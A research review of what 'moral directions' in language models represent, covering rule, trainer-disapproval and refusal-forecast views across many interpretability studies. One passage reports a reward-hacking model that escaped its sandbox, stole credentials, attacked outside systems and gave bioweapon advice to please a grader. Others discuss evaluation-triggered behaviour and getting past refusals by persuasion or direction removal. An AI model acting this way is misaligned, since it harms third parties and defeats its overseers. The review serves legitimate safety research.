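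If every rule has its own direction, the view is harder to refute but also harder to distinguish from the view that the directions represent topics. A direction that responds to copyright whether or not the developer restricts it represents copyright as a topic. The verdict on an act may also carry little information about rules. Shi (2026), in *Rule vs. Consequence*, found one direction for whether a moral question was framed in terms of rules or consequences, and another for whether the judgment was permissive or prohibitive. Each was almost uncorrelated with what the other measured, with correlations below 0.04. This is only weak evidence against the view, because it concerns how a question is worded and not who made the rule.

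### How a topic leads to an answer

A model might also follow its developer's rule without having a direction that represents that rule. It could detect Chinese politics and have separately learned to respond to that topic with propaganda. The rule would then lie in the connection between the topic and the response, much as a thermostat turns on the heating when the temperature drops without representing anyone's wishes.

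A follow-up, *How Alignment Routes* (Frank, 2026), looked for such connections in three models. In each, one attention head partway through the network responded to sensitive content and influenced later heads that pushed the answer towards refusal. Disabling the earlier head weakened most of the later heads that Frank tested. But in a first test of written answers, disabling it in Phi-4-mini left all 30 refusals in place, and only a much wider intervention reduced them to 18. So the earlier head is at most a small part of how the model applies a rule, and the study covers only refusals.

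In the first paper, Frank also removed the political direction itself, and claims that this lifted censorship in most of the models. The evidence that it made answers more accurate is thin. In the three models where it reportedly worked best, accurate answers rose from 15 to 17 out of 32, and evasive ones fell from six to four. After the removal, 39% of Qwen3-8B's answers described the wrong event, for example Pearl Harbor instead of Tiananmen. If the direction represented only "my developer restricts this", removing it should leave the facts intact. In Qwen3-8B, at least, the direction seems to carry information about the topic as well.

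The models retain the facts they are trained not to state. In Casademunt, Cywinski and colleagues (2026), *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, censored Chinese models could accurately classify their own false answers as false. Training had changed their answers without making them treat those answers as true. Similarly, a model could learn to avoid a subject without coming to represent it as wrong, and the political rules would then leave its moral direction mostly unaffected.

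A developer's norm also need not lead to refusal. On 16 political questions in Chinese, Qwen2.5-7B refused one, Qwen3-8B refused four and two later Qwen3.5 models refused none. Over the same generations, the average slant of the remaining answers rose from 4.33 to 4.83 and then 5.00, on a scale where 1 is neutral and 5 is propaganda. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar pattern in DeepSeek, with outright blocking on only 12 of 646 sensitive topics but widespread slanting. Activation along a direction that represents the norm should therefore stay high in the newer Qwen models, while activation along one that predicts refusal should not.

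The trend is based on very few questions. Three fewer refusals would have put Qwen3-8B level with Qwen2.5-7B. When Frank extended a separate survey from 8 questions to 32, one model's apparent bias fell from 88 percentage points to 9. Another language model assigned the slant scores, and in a related task it labelled 43 answers as evasive when a human agreed on only 14.

Political restrictions could still be linked to another candidate for what the direction represents, since Jiang and colleagues' value axis gives low readings on political questions.

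### Models trained on different constitutions

A more direct test would be to train two copies of a model on different constitutions, which are documents that describe how it should behave, and compare the copies' moral directions. If the direction represents the developer's norms, an act that one constitution forbids and the other allows should score high on the direction in only one copy.

Several groups have trained copies of the same model on different values or personas. *Open Character Training* (2025) gave three open models 11 different personas, each from its own handwritten constitution. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, trained copies of Qwen3-8B on 64 sets of six values from Anthropic's constitution. They computed a direction for each value before this training, to predict its effects. None of these studies compares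 a moral direction between the trained copies, and a search found no other study that does.

Liu, Bhatia and colleagues provide evidence about shaping. They trained models on one value at a time and measured how each model's adherence to other values changed. These changes had a correlation of 0.45 with the similarity between the directions for the two values, but only 0.05 with the similarity between their written descriptions. So the effect of a written value depends partly on how the model already represents it. The overall pattern of similarities among 66 values was also much the same in models from Ai2 and Alibaba.

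That agreement weakens one of Frank's arguments. Frank found a cosine of 0.004 between the political directions of Qwen3-8B and GLM-4-9B, and concluded that each developer's training had produced its own representation. But the dimensions of two separately trained networks don't correspond, so even an identical concept would probably give a cosine near zero. Comparing patterns of similarity within each model avoids this problem.

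The closest work to the missing study is *ATLAS* (Seneque, Ho and colleagues, 2026), which compared a small Gemma model trained with a constitution against a version trained with a random control. It found a difference in the hidden states that was linked to behaviour, but this difference is not a moral direction. *ATLAS* also reports the same structure in recordings from mouse brains, which suggests that its criteria for a match may be too loose to tell us much about constitutions.

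Che and Wu (2026), in *Constitutional Value Potentials*, put the rules in the prompt instead. They kept the request the same, for example asking for help removing a wasp nest without a professional, and reversed the instruction about which of two values should take priority. In three Qwen models, readings along one shared axis predicted violations of the instruction before the model began to answer. The readings ranked a violating case above a complying one 79 to 88% of the time, compared with 68 to 70% for a classifier that saw only the text. Most of the signal remained after they removed a refusal direction, and a weaker signal remained when the prompt stated no priority.

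The axis therefore seems to track how the model will resolve the conflict, whether or not anyone has given it a rule. Che and Wu's analysis provides little evidence about whether the axis also represents the rule, because they subtract the average hidden state under each version of the instruction. This subtraction removes any overall shift caused by reversing the rule, and the developer's-norms view predicts such a shift.

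## The view that it predicts the trainer's disapproval

Post-training rewards high-scoring answers. A model that could predict an answer's score before giving it might do well, so the model could have learned to estimate the score. On this view, a high reading on the moral direction means the model predicts that the people or programs scoring it would mark the answer down.

If this view is correct, the direction must follow the scores that raters actually give, even when those scores conflict with morality and the developer's written rules. Suppose a user shares a bad poem and is clearly proud of it. Honest criticism is not morally wrong, and the developer may ask for it in the rules, but raters may prefer flattery. If they do, the direction should have a higher value for the criticism than for the flattery.

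Models seem to hold some information about how well they will score. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) trained a small network to predict whether a model's answer would be correct, using the model's hidden state before it began to answer. The predictions stayed about as good when the network could use less than 1% of the hidden state's entries. The paper also tested four early layers of a Qwen model, one at a time. Setting the most useful 1% of entries to zero cut accuracy on maths problems from 75% to an average of 20%, while zeroing random entries did almost no harm. Zeroing the useful entries hardly affected recall of facts in the one layer where they tested it.

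Xu and colleagues call these interventions preliminary, partly because the chosen entries may overlap with ones that have unusually large values, and removing those could damage the model whatever they represent. The score in this study also depends only on whether the answer is right, so a model could predict it from the question's difficulty without representing anyone's opinion of the answer.

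### Scores that depart from the written rules

If raters always applied the developer's rules perfectly, this view would make the same predictions as the view that the direction represents the developer's norms. There is now fairly direct evidence that scores don't always match the rules. *From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026) turned Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude into a rubric of 329 behaviours, such as overstating certainty or giving excessively harsh feedback, and used 89 of them in its experiments.

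Three open models then ranked candidate answers with the constitution as their guide, and each model also scored the same answers on every behaviour. The researchers looked for the weights that best predicted each model's rankings from its scores:

reward = w₁ × (score on behaviour 1) + w₂ × (score on behaviour 2) + …

A positive weight means that an answer ranks higher when it shows more of the behaviour, with the other scores held fixed. The constitution discourages sycophancy, which is telling users what they want to hear. All three models ranked answers with the constitution to guide them, but the weight on sycophancy was still positive for Gemma 3 12B. It was close to zero for Qwen3 14B and negative for GPT-OSS 20B.

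The rankings came from AI models, so they don't show how human raters judge. A weight can also be misleading when many of the behaviours overlap, and the weight on sycophancy may partly reflect something the rubric missed, such as warmth. But many developers train with automated scorers, which count as trainers too.

A small bias in the scores can have a large effect on the trained model. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses an idealised form of post-training that multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(br), where r is the answer's reward and b is the strength of the training, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. If a model is equally likely to agree with a user's false belief or correct it, and agreement earns a reward of 1 while correction earns 0, training with b = 1 makes agreement about 2.7 times as likely as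 correction. The probability of agreement rises from 50% to 73%. If it had started at 1%, the same bias would raise it to less than 3%. The raters' bias therefore has the largest effect where the model was undecided. Shapira and colleagues found that rewards favouring agreement over correction were common in their experiments.

The scores also override the rules in less obvious ways. Gaebler and colleagues altered some preference labels to favour gender stereotypes in job recommendations, then trained ordinary reward models on the labels. Language models trained with these rewards gave more stereotyped advice about jobs and also about films, which the training had not covered.

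All of this concerns where a model's behaviour comes from. Like a developer's constitution, it doesn't show what the model represents. To support the view, researchers need to find a direction in the hidden states that varies with reward itself, and two studies from 2026 come close to finding one.

### A direction built from a guessing game

Jiang and colleagues built their value axis from a game. A player receives a paragraph and rewrites it to satisfy a hidden rule, such as including a dash. The user replies +1 if the rewrite satisfies the rule and −1 if it doesn't, and the player has up to five attempts at each paragraph. Once the player works out the rule, it succeeds on the first attempt. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 300 of these games, which let them choose when the player discovered the rule, and ran the text through Qwen3-8B.

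They then took the first new paragraph after the discovery and split it at the token that satisfied the rule. For example, if the player satisfies the rule by adding a dash to a sentence, the split comes at the dash. The value axis is the mean hidden state after the split minus the mean hidden state before it, averaged over the games. The idea is that the player already knows the rule, so its prospects improve as soon as it writes the dash.

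On 25 rules that were not used to build the axis, tokens after the split scored higher than tokens before it more than 95% of the time (an AUROC above 0.95). But a direction that only tracked position would also score well on this test, because the tokens after the split come later in the paragraph. The axis's behaviour on unrelated tasks is better evidence that it represents more than position.

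On competition maths problems, the axis read higher when Qwen said its answer was correct. The pattern reversed when Qwen was asked whether its answer was *incorrect*, so the axis does not just respond to the word "yes". The reading dropped when the model stopped to reconsider. It was also higher for working code than for the same code with its lines shuffled, though ordinary bugs made less difference. Steering towards low value made the model doubt itself and change course more often, while steering towards high value made it persist and explain its code less.

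The best evidence for the disapproval view comes from an experiment in which Jiang and colleagues rewarded an arbitrary choice. They trained each of 50 copies of the model to pick one particular word, such as "grapefruit", from a list. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. Before training, the preferred word had the highest reading on the axis in 21% of trials, which is about chance. After training, it had the highest reading in 36.2%. In ten other copies trained to avoid a word, the share of trials in which that word had the lowest reading rose from 21.9% to 27.3%. The effect extended to programming, where a copy asked to use its preferred word in variable names wrote fewer comments, as it did when steered towards high value.

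There is nothing good about the word "grapefruit", so a direction that represented only real goodness should not have moved. But if the direction represented the score an answer would earn, it should have ranked the preferred word first nearly as often as the trained copies chose it, which was 88% of the time. It did so much less often, so most of what the training taught these models must be represented outside this direction.

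The same paper includes another direction, the boundary axis, that may suit the view better. Jiang and colleagues define it as the difference between the paragraph in which the player first satisfied the rule and the next paragraph, which the player wrote after receiving a +1. Both paragraphs satisfy the rule, but only the later one follows the user's approval. In ten of the word-trained copies, the preferred word's reading on this axis rose even where the word only appeared in the user's list, before the model had answered. The word's ranking in the list barely changed on the value axis.

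Steering gave a similar contrast. In the model without word training, adding the boundary axis at a word in the user's list raised the model's chance of choosing it from 37.7% to 44.1%. Adding the value axis there did not help. The researchers suggest that the boundary axis represents how good something is, meaning how likely it is to earn the user's approval. This is close to the disapproval view, except that the approval comes from a user in the conversation rather than a trainer. But the boundary axis might instead represent certainty about the rule, because the player has just had its guess confirmed.

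### Low readings on political questions

Jiang and colleagues also measured the value axis just before the model began answering each of about 57,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Questions about whether Taiwan is part of China had some of the lowest readings, and politically sensitive prompts were least common among those with the highest readings. The base model did not show these patterns. The disapproval view predicts roughly this result for a Chinese model, since trainers who enforce censorship would mark down many possible answers to such questions.

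But a request for a one-paragraph synopsis of *Swan Lake* also scored near the bottom, and no trainer is likely to object to that. Among the lowest-scoring quarter of prompts, 72% allowed many good answers, compared with 54% in the highest-scoring quarter. A third of the highest quarter asked the model to extract information from text the user supplied, and none of the lowest quarter did. Unlike disapproval, uncertainty about what a good answer would look like explains the low scores of both the *Swan Lake* and Taiwan prompts.

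The comparison with the base model also has a weakness. The researchers measured both models along the same direction, but the base model might represent the same thing along a somewhat different one. Its readings would then look flat even if it did distinguish the prompts.

### A direction built from rewards in a maze

In the guessing game, the model could read the user's verdicts. Han, Chalmers and Izmailov's *How's it going?* (2026) instead used rewards that the model never sees. They placed several models in a maze whose tiles were emoji chosen to have no good or bad associations. At each step, the model read its location and the emoji on each side, and replied with a compass direction.

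One emoji carried a penalty, another carried a reward, and each step along the rest of the path carried a small penalty. *functional-wellbeing*, Africa's replication of the study, gives these values as −10, +20 and −0.1. The training algorithm used them to adjust the model's weights, so the model gradually learned to seek the rewarded emoji and avoid the penalized one.

After training, Han and colleagues averaged the model's hidden states over runs that ended on the penalised emoji and subtracted the average over all other runs. This gave a punishment vector, and the same steps with the rewarded emoji gave a reward vector. The two pointed in nearly opposite directions, with a cosine of about −0.85. Some of this opposition comes from the method, since each vector subtracts the runs that define the other. If the three kinds of run were equally common and equally different from one another,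 the method alone would give a cosine of −0.5.

In a replication that is still in progress, Africa reports a cosine of −0.86 for Qwen3-14B, which is well beyond the −0.5 baseline, but only −0.54 for Qwen3-4B. In a Llama model that failed to learn the maze, the cosine was +0.09.

Outside the maze, adding the punishment vector made models write more negatively, express less confidence in their answers, fall into loops of self-doubt and refuse more requests. Adding the reward vector had the opposite effects. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) reports that the changes in confidence, self-doubt and refusal of harmless requests happened together. Nothing in the maze was moral or forbidden, so a direction can cause refusals without representing wrongness or a rule against the request.

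These effects remained when the emoji were swapped, so they depend on which emoji earned the reward, not on the emoji themselves. The vectors also worked in copies of the models that had not been trained on the maze, and similar effects appeared in base models. Han and colleagues conclude that the training "recruited" an axis that already existed.

Researchers find moral directions in base models, whose answers nobody has scored, so the axis cannot have begun as an estimate of the trainer's scores. This rules out a simple version of the disapproval view. In a better version, base models learn a general good–bad axis from text, and post-training then attaches the trainer's scores to it. This would explain both the base-model finding and why an arbitrary rewarded word can move along the value axis.

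The maze study is weaker support for that version than it first appears, because most of the effects remained when the researchers replaced reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns by imitating examples and receives no rewards. The axis may therefore respond to what the model has learned about which moves lead to success, however it learned this.

Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, gives another reason to doubt that the axis predicts anything. When Han and colleagues tested it on maths problems, they took the reading immediately after telling the model whether its answer was right, so the axis could have been responding to the verdict the model had just read. In the maze, they took the reading as the model chose its final move, when the prompt already showed which emoji lay in each direction. Williams also points out that rewards in training change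 a model's weights from outside, so the model can learn from them without representing reward internally.

### Success and approval

Neither team describes its axis as a prediction of what a trainer would think. Jiang and colleagues think the value axis represents how likely the model's current strategy is to achieve its goals. Han and colleagues think theirs tracks whether things are going well for the model, judged by its own goals. They call it a functional welfare axis, where "functional" means they make no claim about whether the model feels anything.

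Success and approval usually coincide in these experiments. A correct answer to a maths problem, for example, both achieves the goal and pleases the trainer. They would differ if a model were halfway through writing a convincing phishing email, because the task would be going well but a trainer would mark the answer down heavily. The value axis points towards good outcomes, so here it should read high if it tracks success and low if it tracks the trainer's disapproval. Cases like this would test the view much better than more maths problems.

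One experiment varied whether the model was given a sign that it was being tested. Jiang and colleagues built a value axis for a Llama-based model that other researchers had trained to treat any mention of a fictional company, Wood Labs, as a sign of evaluation, and to write its code differently in response. On coding questions, this model's value readings were about 0.7 standard deviations higher in the Wood Labs setting than in an ordinary one, whereas the original model showed almost no difference. The trained model may have associated evaluation with reward. But as the researchers say, it may also have had a clearer idea of how to succeed, because its training had taught it exactly what to write during evaluations.

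Apparently nobody has yet compared the value axis or the functional welfare axis with a moral direction. It would be simple to build a moral direction in Qwen3-8B and take its cosine with the value axis, but the result might be hard to interpret. Liga and colleagues found that directions built from moral and non-moral judgments overlap heavily, so a high cosine might show only that both directions separate good from bad.

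A low cosine would be hard to interpret too. Williams reports a cosine of only 0.12 between the functional welfare axis and an axis running from unpleasant to pleasant emotions. That is well above chance in a space with thousands of dimensions, but the two directions are still close to perpendicular, even though both seem to relate to good and bad. These models may have several loosely related directions for good and bad, and a moral direction could lie closest to any of them.

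### Calculating a score from behaviour alone

The mathematics behind DPO lets us work out a trainer's scores from the behaviour of any model, including one that represents no trainer. So being able to work out these scores for a model that developers trained on preferences doesn't show that the view is right for that model.

Preference training usually aims for a high reward while keeping the model close to a reference model, normally the model as it was before this stage. Write x for the prompt, y for an answer, r(x, y) for the reward, and β for how strongly the training holds the model near the reference. The probabilities that best meet this aim are

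π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities of all answers to x add up to 1. (A large β means a gentle change here, so it works the opposite way from b in the sycophancy example.) Taking logarithms and rearranging, as in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), gives

r(x, y) = β log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it disappears when we compare two answers to the same prompt.

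Suppose the model was equally likely to praise or criticise the user's bad poem before training, and afterwards it praises it 80% of the time. The logarithm of the ratio is 0.47 for praise and −0.92 for criticism. The difference is 1.39, and multiplying by β = 0.1 gives 0.14. The trained model therefore behaves as if praise earned 0.14 more reward than criticism.

We calculated this from the two sets of probabilities alone. The answer would be the same if the model had become more flattering by imitating thank-you letters that no rater had scored, or if the "model" were a printed table of prompts and answer probabilities. Any pattern of answers is the best possible one under some reward, provided the reference model could also have produced those answers. A score calculated from behaviour is therefore no evidence that anything inside the model represents a score, let alone a trainer.

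The same formula also shows that comparing answers to the same prompt would give better evidence. If a trainer adds 5 points to every answer to one prompt, the best probabilities don't change, because Z(x) absorbs the 5 points. The model's behaviour can therefore reveal which answer to a prompt the trainer prefers, but not whether the trainer likes answers to one prompt more than answers to another. A moral direction makes comparisons between prompts, for example between a request about theft and a request about gardening.

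So if a direction predicts from the prompt alone how well an answer will score, it contains information that we could not have worked out from this formula. Xu and colleagues found such information about correctness. Supporting the disapproval view requires the same result for ratings, using equally difficult prompts that trainers treat differently.

### When training rewards cheating

Another way to test the view is to reward a model for bad conduct. If the model treats conduct as wrong only because it expects a low score, it should stop treating conduct as wrong once that conduct reliably earns high scores. We might also expect the change to affect only the conduct that the training rewarded.

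*Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026) describes what happened when Anthropic did this on a large scale. Its researchers used reinforcement learning to train a model the size of Claude Opus in 80 environments where they knew a model could cheat. The model learned to cheat, which is known as reward hacking, and its bad conduct went well beyond the cheating that earned rewards in training. In simulated cybersecurity tests, it broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked other organisations' systems to get an answer key. The model they started from never carried out unauthorised attacks in these tests. The trained model also gave advice on making biological weapons when this would satisfy a grader.

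On one reading, this counts against the disapproval view. The model still associated cheating with other bad conduct even though cheating now earned high scores, so learning to cheat made it more willing to misbehave in other ways. But the pattern of misconduct doesn't fit this reading very well. The model's written reasoning showed a strong desire to satisfy the grader or get a high score, and the model appeared well behaved in tests with no clear grader and no way to earn reward by misbehaving. If it had become worse in general, it should have misbehaved in those tests too.

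The results fit better with a model that works out what the grader wants and acts on it. They support part of the view, because they suggest that training can make a model pay close attention to how a grader will score it. They give much less support to the claim that the *moral* direction represents this score. In one simulation, the model attacked an outside organisation after describing that organisation's systems as real, so it may have represented the act as wrong and done it for the score anyway. In that case, it would have had separate representations of wrongness and of the grader's likely verdict.

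Qi and colleagues describe what the model did and what it wrote while reasoning, but this evidence cannot separate these possibilities. Researchers could separate them by taking readings along a moral direction before and after this training. If the direction represents the trainer's expected disapproval, the reading for cheating should fall once cheating begins to earn high scores. If it represents wrongness, the reading should stay about the same, however often the model cheats.

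## The view that it forecasts the model's own refusal

A single direction largely controls whether a chatbot refuses a request, according to *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). Researchers usually build this direction from harmful and harmless requests, as they do some moral directions, and have often interpreted it as a measure of harmfulness. Because the model refuses nearly all of the harmful requests and almost none of the harmless ones, a high reading might instead mean that the model predicts it will refuse.

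If this view is correct, the direction should track whether the model refuses, even when that doesn't match whether the request is harmful. Activation along it should be high when a model mistakes a question about killing a Python process for one about violence and declines to answer. It should also be high when a chatbot with no internet access declines to book a table, although nothing is wrong with the request. It should be low when the model is about to write a phishing email.

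The view cannot be true of every moral direction. Researchers find moral directions in base models, which seldom refuse anything, and often build these directions from phrases such as "mocking a crying child", which contain no request to refuse. The view is most plausible for directions built from harmful and harmless requests in a post-trained chatbot.

### Requests where harm and refusal come apart

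*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studies the requests that chatbots get wrong. It compares hidden states at the last token of the user's request and the last token of the whole prompt, which comes slightly later because the chat format adds markers to show that the user has finished. The model has processed the entire request at both tokens.

At each token, they located the cluster of harmful requests that the model refused and the cluster of harmless requests that it accepted. Then they checked which cluster the model's mistakes were closer to:

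| Where they read the hidden state | Harmful requests the model accepted | Harmless requests the model refused |
|---|---|---|
| Last token of the request | closer to refused harmful requests | closer to accepted harmless requests |
| Last token of the prompt | closer to accepted harmless requests | closer to refused harmful requests |

The hidden states group by harm at the end of the request and by what the model is about to do at the end of the prompt. Zhao and colleagues also tested neighbouring tokens, and only the last token of the request showed the grouping by harm in every model. *HARC* (2026) reports that harm and refusal have separate directions in five model families.

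The choice of token is very important because a researcher using the same requests and the same subtraction can get a harm direction at one token and a refusal direction a few tokens later.

The harm reading can also stay high when no refusal follows. Zhao and colleagues built a classifier from it and tested it on harmful requests that used persuasion to get past the model's refusals. In Qwen2, the classifier identified 75% of these requests as harmful, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a model trained to detect unsafe content. If the reading were a forecast of refusal, it should have been low in these cases.

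Zhao and colleagues point out a weakness in the clustering evidence. The states at the end of the prompt might still group by harm, with some harmless prompts misclassified as harmful. A model that refuses the question about the Python process may have already classified it as dangerous by that point.

The angle between the two directions doesn't settle this either, although their cosine was only around 0.1 in Llama 2. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) found that hidden states at the end of the prompt vary along only about 8 to 15 effective dimensions in four chatbots, far fewer than at the words of the request. A direction from the request and one from the end of the prompt will therefore tend to be nearly perpendicular whatever they represent.

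### Asking whether a request could cause harm

Zhao and colleagues designed a better test, which they call reply inversion. In an ordinary chat, a harmful request leads to a negative reply such as "Sorry", so a direction for harm and a direction for refusal have the same effect. Zhao and colleagues instead asked the model whether the request could cause harm and told it to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" if not, so a harmful request now called for an affirmative reply.

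Their worked examples are a request to make a cake and a request to make a bomb:

| Request | No steering | Steering along the harm direction | Adding the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | "No" | "Certainly" (direction added) | "No" |
| Make a bomb | "Certainly" | "No" (direction subtracted) | "No" |

Adding the harm direction to a harmless request generally changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction mostly left it at "No". Zhao and colleagues conclude that the harm direction changes how the model judges the request and that the refusal direction triggers words of refusal.

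The cake example by itself is weak evidence about the refusal direction, because the answer is already "No", so a push towards "No" would look the same as no effect. The bomb example is more informative, because adding the refusal direction made the model answer that making a bomb could *not* cause harm. A direction for harm should have made it more likely to answer "Certainly".

A commenter on the forum LessWrong, jamies, objected that "No" answers the question, whereas a model that refused would decline to answer it. The steering might therefore show the refusal direction failing to produce a refusal. Zhao replied that the "refusal rate" in this test is the rate of "No", because the prompt allows only two answers. The direction's name describes what it does, and it may work in a shallow way, by bringing out whichever words carry a negative meaning in the context. Zhao expected that without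 the instruction to choose between the two words, the model would sometimes decline and sometimes answer "No".

This exchange is also a problem for the forecast view, because "No, this could not cause harm" is a cooperative answer, not a refusal. If the same direction produces "Sorry" in a chat and "No" in a quiz, it looks more like a push towards negative words than an expectation of refusing.

Reply inversion works better in some models than in others. When Reblitz-Richardson repeated the test, adding the harm direction changed 33% of the replies in Qwen2.5-14B and 23% in Llama-3.1-8B. In a stricter version, which used the same steering strength for the harm direction and a random one, the harm direction changed none of Llama's replies and pushed them slightly towards "safe". The evidence for a difference between the two directions is therefore much stronger in Qwen than in Llama.

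The same study built a refusal direction from requests the model would refuse or answer, and a moral direction from acts it would approve or disapprove of, both at the end of the prompt. The cosine between them was 0.10 in OLMo-3 and 0.08 in Llama-3.1-8B. Unrelated directions at that token often have larger cosines, so there was no detectable overlap. In Qwen2.5-7B the cosine was 0.32, which is still within the range for unrelated directions, but a link is harder to rule out. So a moral direction built from verdicts is probably not a refusal direction, at least in OLMo-3 and Llama.

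Refusal can still depend on moral information. Reblitz-Richardson took 42 pairs of matched requests in OLMo-3 and copied hidden-state information from one request's run into the other's. Copying only the 16 main directions that separate moral from neutral text reproduced 66% of the full effect on moral judgment but 24% of the effect on refusal. Copying the harm direction alone reproduced 33% of the effect on refusal. This suggests that refusal in OLMo-3 depends mainly on harm and on things outside morality, though the gap between refusal and judgment is uncertain with so few pairs. In Llama the figures were 85% for refusal and 79% for judgment, so refusal there seems to depend much more broadly on moral information.

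### Grammar, format and alarming words

On both the harm view and the forecast view, the direction represents something about the request or the reply. It might instead represent how the text is phrased.

A 2026 forum post tested this view with a direction built from 15 pairs of reply phrases, such as "I can't" and "Of course". The author then wrote 20 sets of four sentences. Each set had an instruction and a statement with harmful content, and an instruction and a statement with neutral content. For example, one set contains a request for a tutorial on making a bomb, a request for one on making a candle, and a factual statement about each.

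Across nine models, the readings depended far more on whether the sentence was an instruction or a statement than on whether it was harmful. The author measured this with partial eta squared, the share of the variation that one factor explains after setting aside what the other factors explain. It averaged 0.638 for grammatical register (instruction or statement) and 0.083 for content. In 77% of the sets, content also had the opposite of the expected effect, with the neutral version getting the higher reading.

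This shows that a direction labeled "refusal" can mostly track grammar. It shows much less about the usual refusal direction, because the author built this one differently. "I can't" and "Of course" open replies and differ in grammar as well as in willingness. *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, a forum post, describes the usual method, which uses whole requests and takes the hidden state at the last token. Harmful and harmless requests are both mostly instructions, so the subtraction should remove most of the difference in register.

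The author anticipated this objection and built another direction from 20 pairs of instructions, such as the bomb and candle requests. Register still dominated, at 0.613 against 0.006 for content. But this direction came from principal component analysis of the differences within each pair, while the usual recipe takes the mean of those differences. The standard form of the analysis subtracts that mean first. If the author used the standard form, the result describes how the differences vary from pair to pair, not what harmful requests have in common. The author also averaged hidden states over each whole sentence, which probably makes grammar more prominent.

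Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) provide stronger evidence in *False Sense of Security* that wording matters. They trained probes to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, and the probes were more than 98% accurate on new prompts from the same datasets. They then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content while keeping the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes correctly classified only 8 to 37% of these prompts as harmless. After a further rewrite changed the structure, accuracy recovered to between 83% and 100%. The probes also raised false alarms on 40 to 80% of harmless questions containing words like "kill".

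These results show what the probes learned, but the models may represent more than that. If most of the harmful training prompts share a format that the harmless ones lack, a probe can succeed by detecting the format instead of harm. A simple classifier that only counted words and short phrases was 84 to 100% accurate on the original task.

An exploratory post by Maruyama and Pace, *harmfulness directions in olmo*, gives an extreme example. In a copy of OLMo 3 saved near the start of training, when the network could hardly have represented harm or refused anything, a difference-of-means direction separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of about 0.9 (0.5 is chance). When a language model reworded the test prompts, scores in the early copies fell to between 0.6 and 0.8.

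The clusters that Zhao and colleagues found are harder to explain by wording. Harmless requests that chatbots refuse tend to contain alarming words, which often cause the refusal, but at their last token these requests still fell closer to the harmless cluster.

### Refusals that have nothing to do with harm

Chatbots also decline requests that are incomplete, require abilities they lack, or treat them as human. These requests should activate a direction that forecasts refusal but not one that represents harm.

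In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) built a separate direction for each of 11 sets of requests, including hate speech, professional advice, missing information and missing abilities. In Gemma-2-9B, most pairs of directions had cosine similarities between 0.4 and 0.6. Directions for safety and policy refusals were closer to one another than to directions for missing abilities or information.

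The steering results were much simpler. Adding any of the 11 directions made the model refuse more requests of every kind, including harmless ones, at nearly the same rates. The directions differed mainly in how they made the model refuse. One might lead it to cite a policy, and another to ask for more context.

*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026), which also studied Gemma-2-9B, found that the stated reason for a refusal can change with the features that are strengthened. Strengthening a group of features linked to harm made the model refuse 8 of 50 ordinary questions. It refused to explain how to learn Spanish, for example, on the ground that this was "a complex and potentially dangerous endeavor". Strengthening features linked to the model's nature as an AI made it refuse 7 of the 50, and the stated reason was then that a language model cannot personally learn anything. *A Unified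 Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) also found that directions for missing knowledge and for safety affect the stated reason.

If any part of these directions forecasts refusal, it should be the part they share. Cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 allow for a substantial shared part, and Joad and colleagues found features that are active across many kinds of refusal. But some of the overlap comes from their method, which computes most of the directions by subtracting the same pool of harmless prompts. This makes the directions more alike regardless of what the refused requests have in common.

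### Models that predict their own refusals

Chatbots can predict their own refusals to some extent, which makes the forecast view more plausible. In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil (2026) showed four models 300 requests, with two paraphrases of each. The requests covered ten sensitive topics and ranged from clearly safe (level 1) to clearly harmful (level 5). Gondil asked each model whether it would refuse, how confident it was and how harmful the request seemed. Gondil then gave the model the same request in a fresh context, without its prediction, and recorded its response.

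Accuracy alone would hide a tendency to predict refusal too often, so Gondil also used two measures from signal detection theory. Let H be the share of refusals that the model predicted, and F the share of answered requests for which it wrongly predicted refusal. With z as the function that converts a proportion into a standard normal score,

sensitivity d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

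A higher d′ means the model better distinguishes requests it will refuse from those it will answer. A negative c means it leans towards predicting refusal, and a positive c towards predicting an answer.

| Model | Accuracy | Sensitivity d′ | Criterion c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.7% | 3.25 | +0.33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93.0% | 3.51 | −0.42 |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.9% | 2.40 | +0.18 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 80.0% | 3.29 | −0.86 |

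Llama was about as good as the Claude models at telling apart the requests it would refuse and those it would answer, but it predicted refusal far too often. Its predictions were right for only 69% of the requests that it almost always answered. Sonnet 4 had a milder form of the same bias. It wrongly predicted refusal 60 times and failed to predict only 3 refusals. All four models were much less accurate, between 56% and 79%, on requests that they refused only some of the time.

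The high scores are weaker evidence of self-knowledge than they seem, because a model could get them by judging how harmful the request is. Gondil reports that models refused 0.3% of level 3 requests and 57% of level 4 requests. If they also answered nearly everything at levels 1 and 2 and refused nearly everything at level 5, a rule that predicts refusal at levels 4 and 5, from the level alone, would be right about 93% of the time. Sonnet 4 did no better, and GPT-5.2 and Llama did worse.

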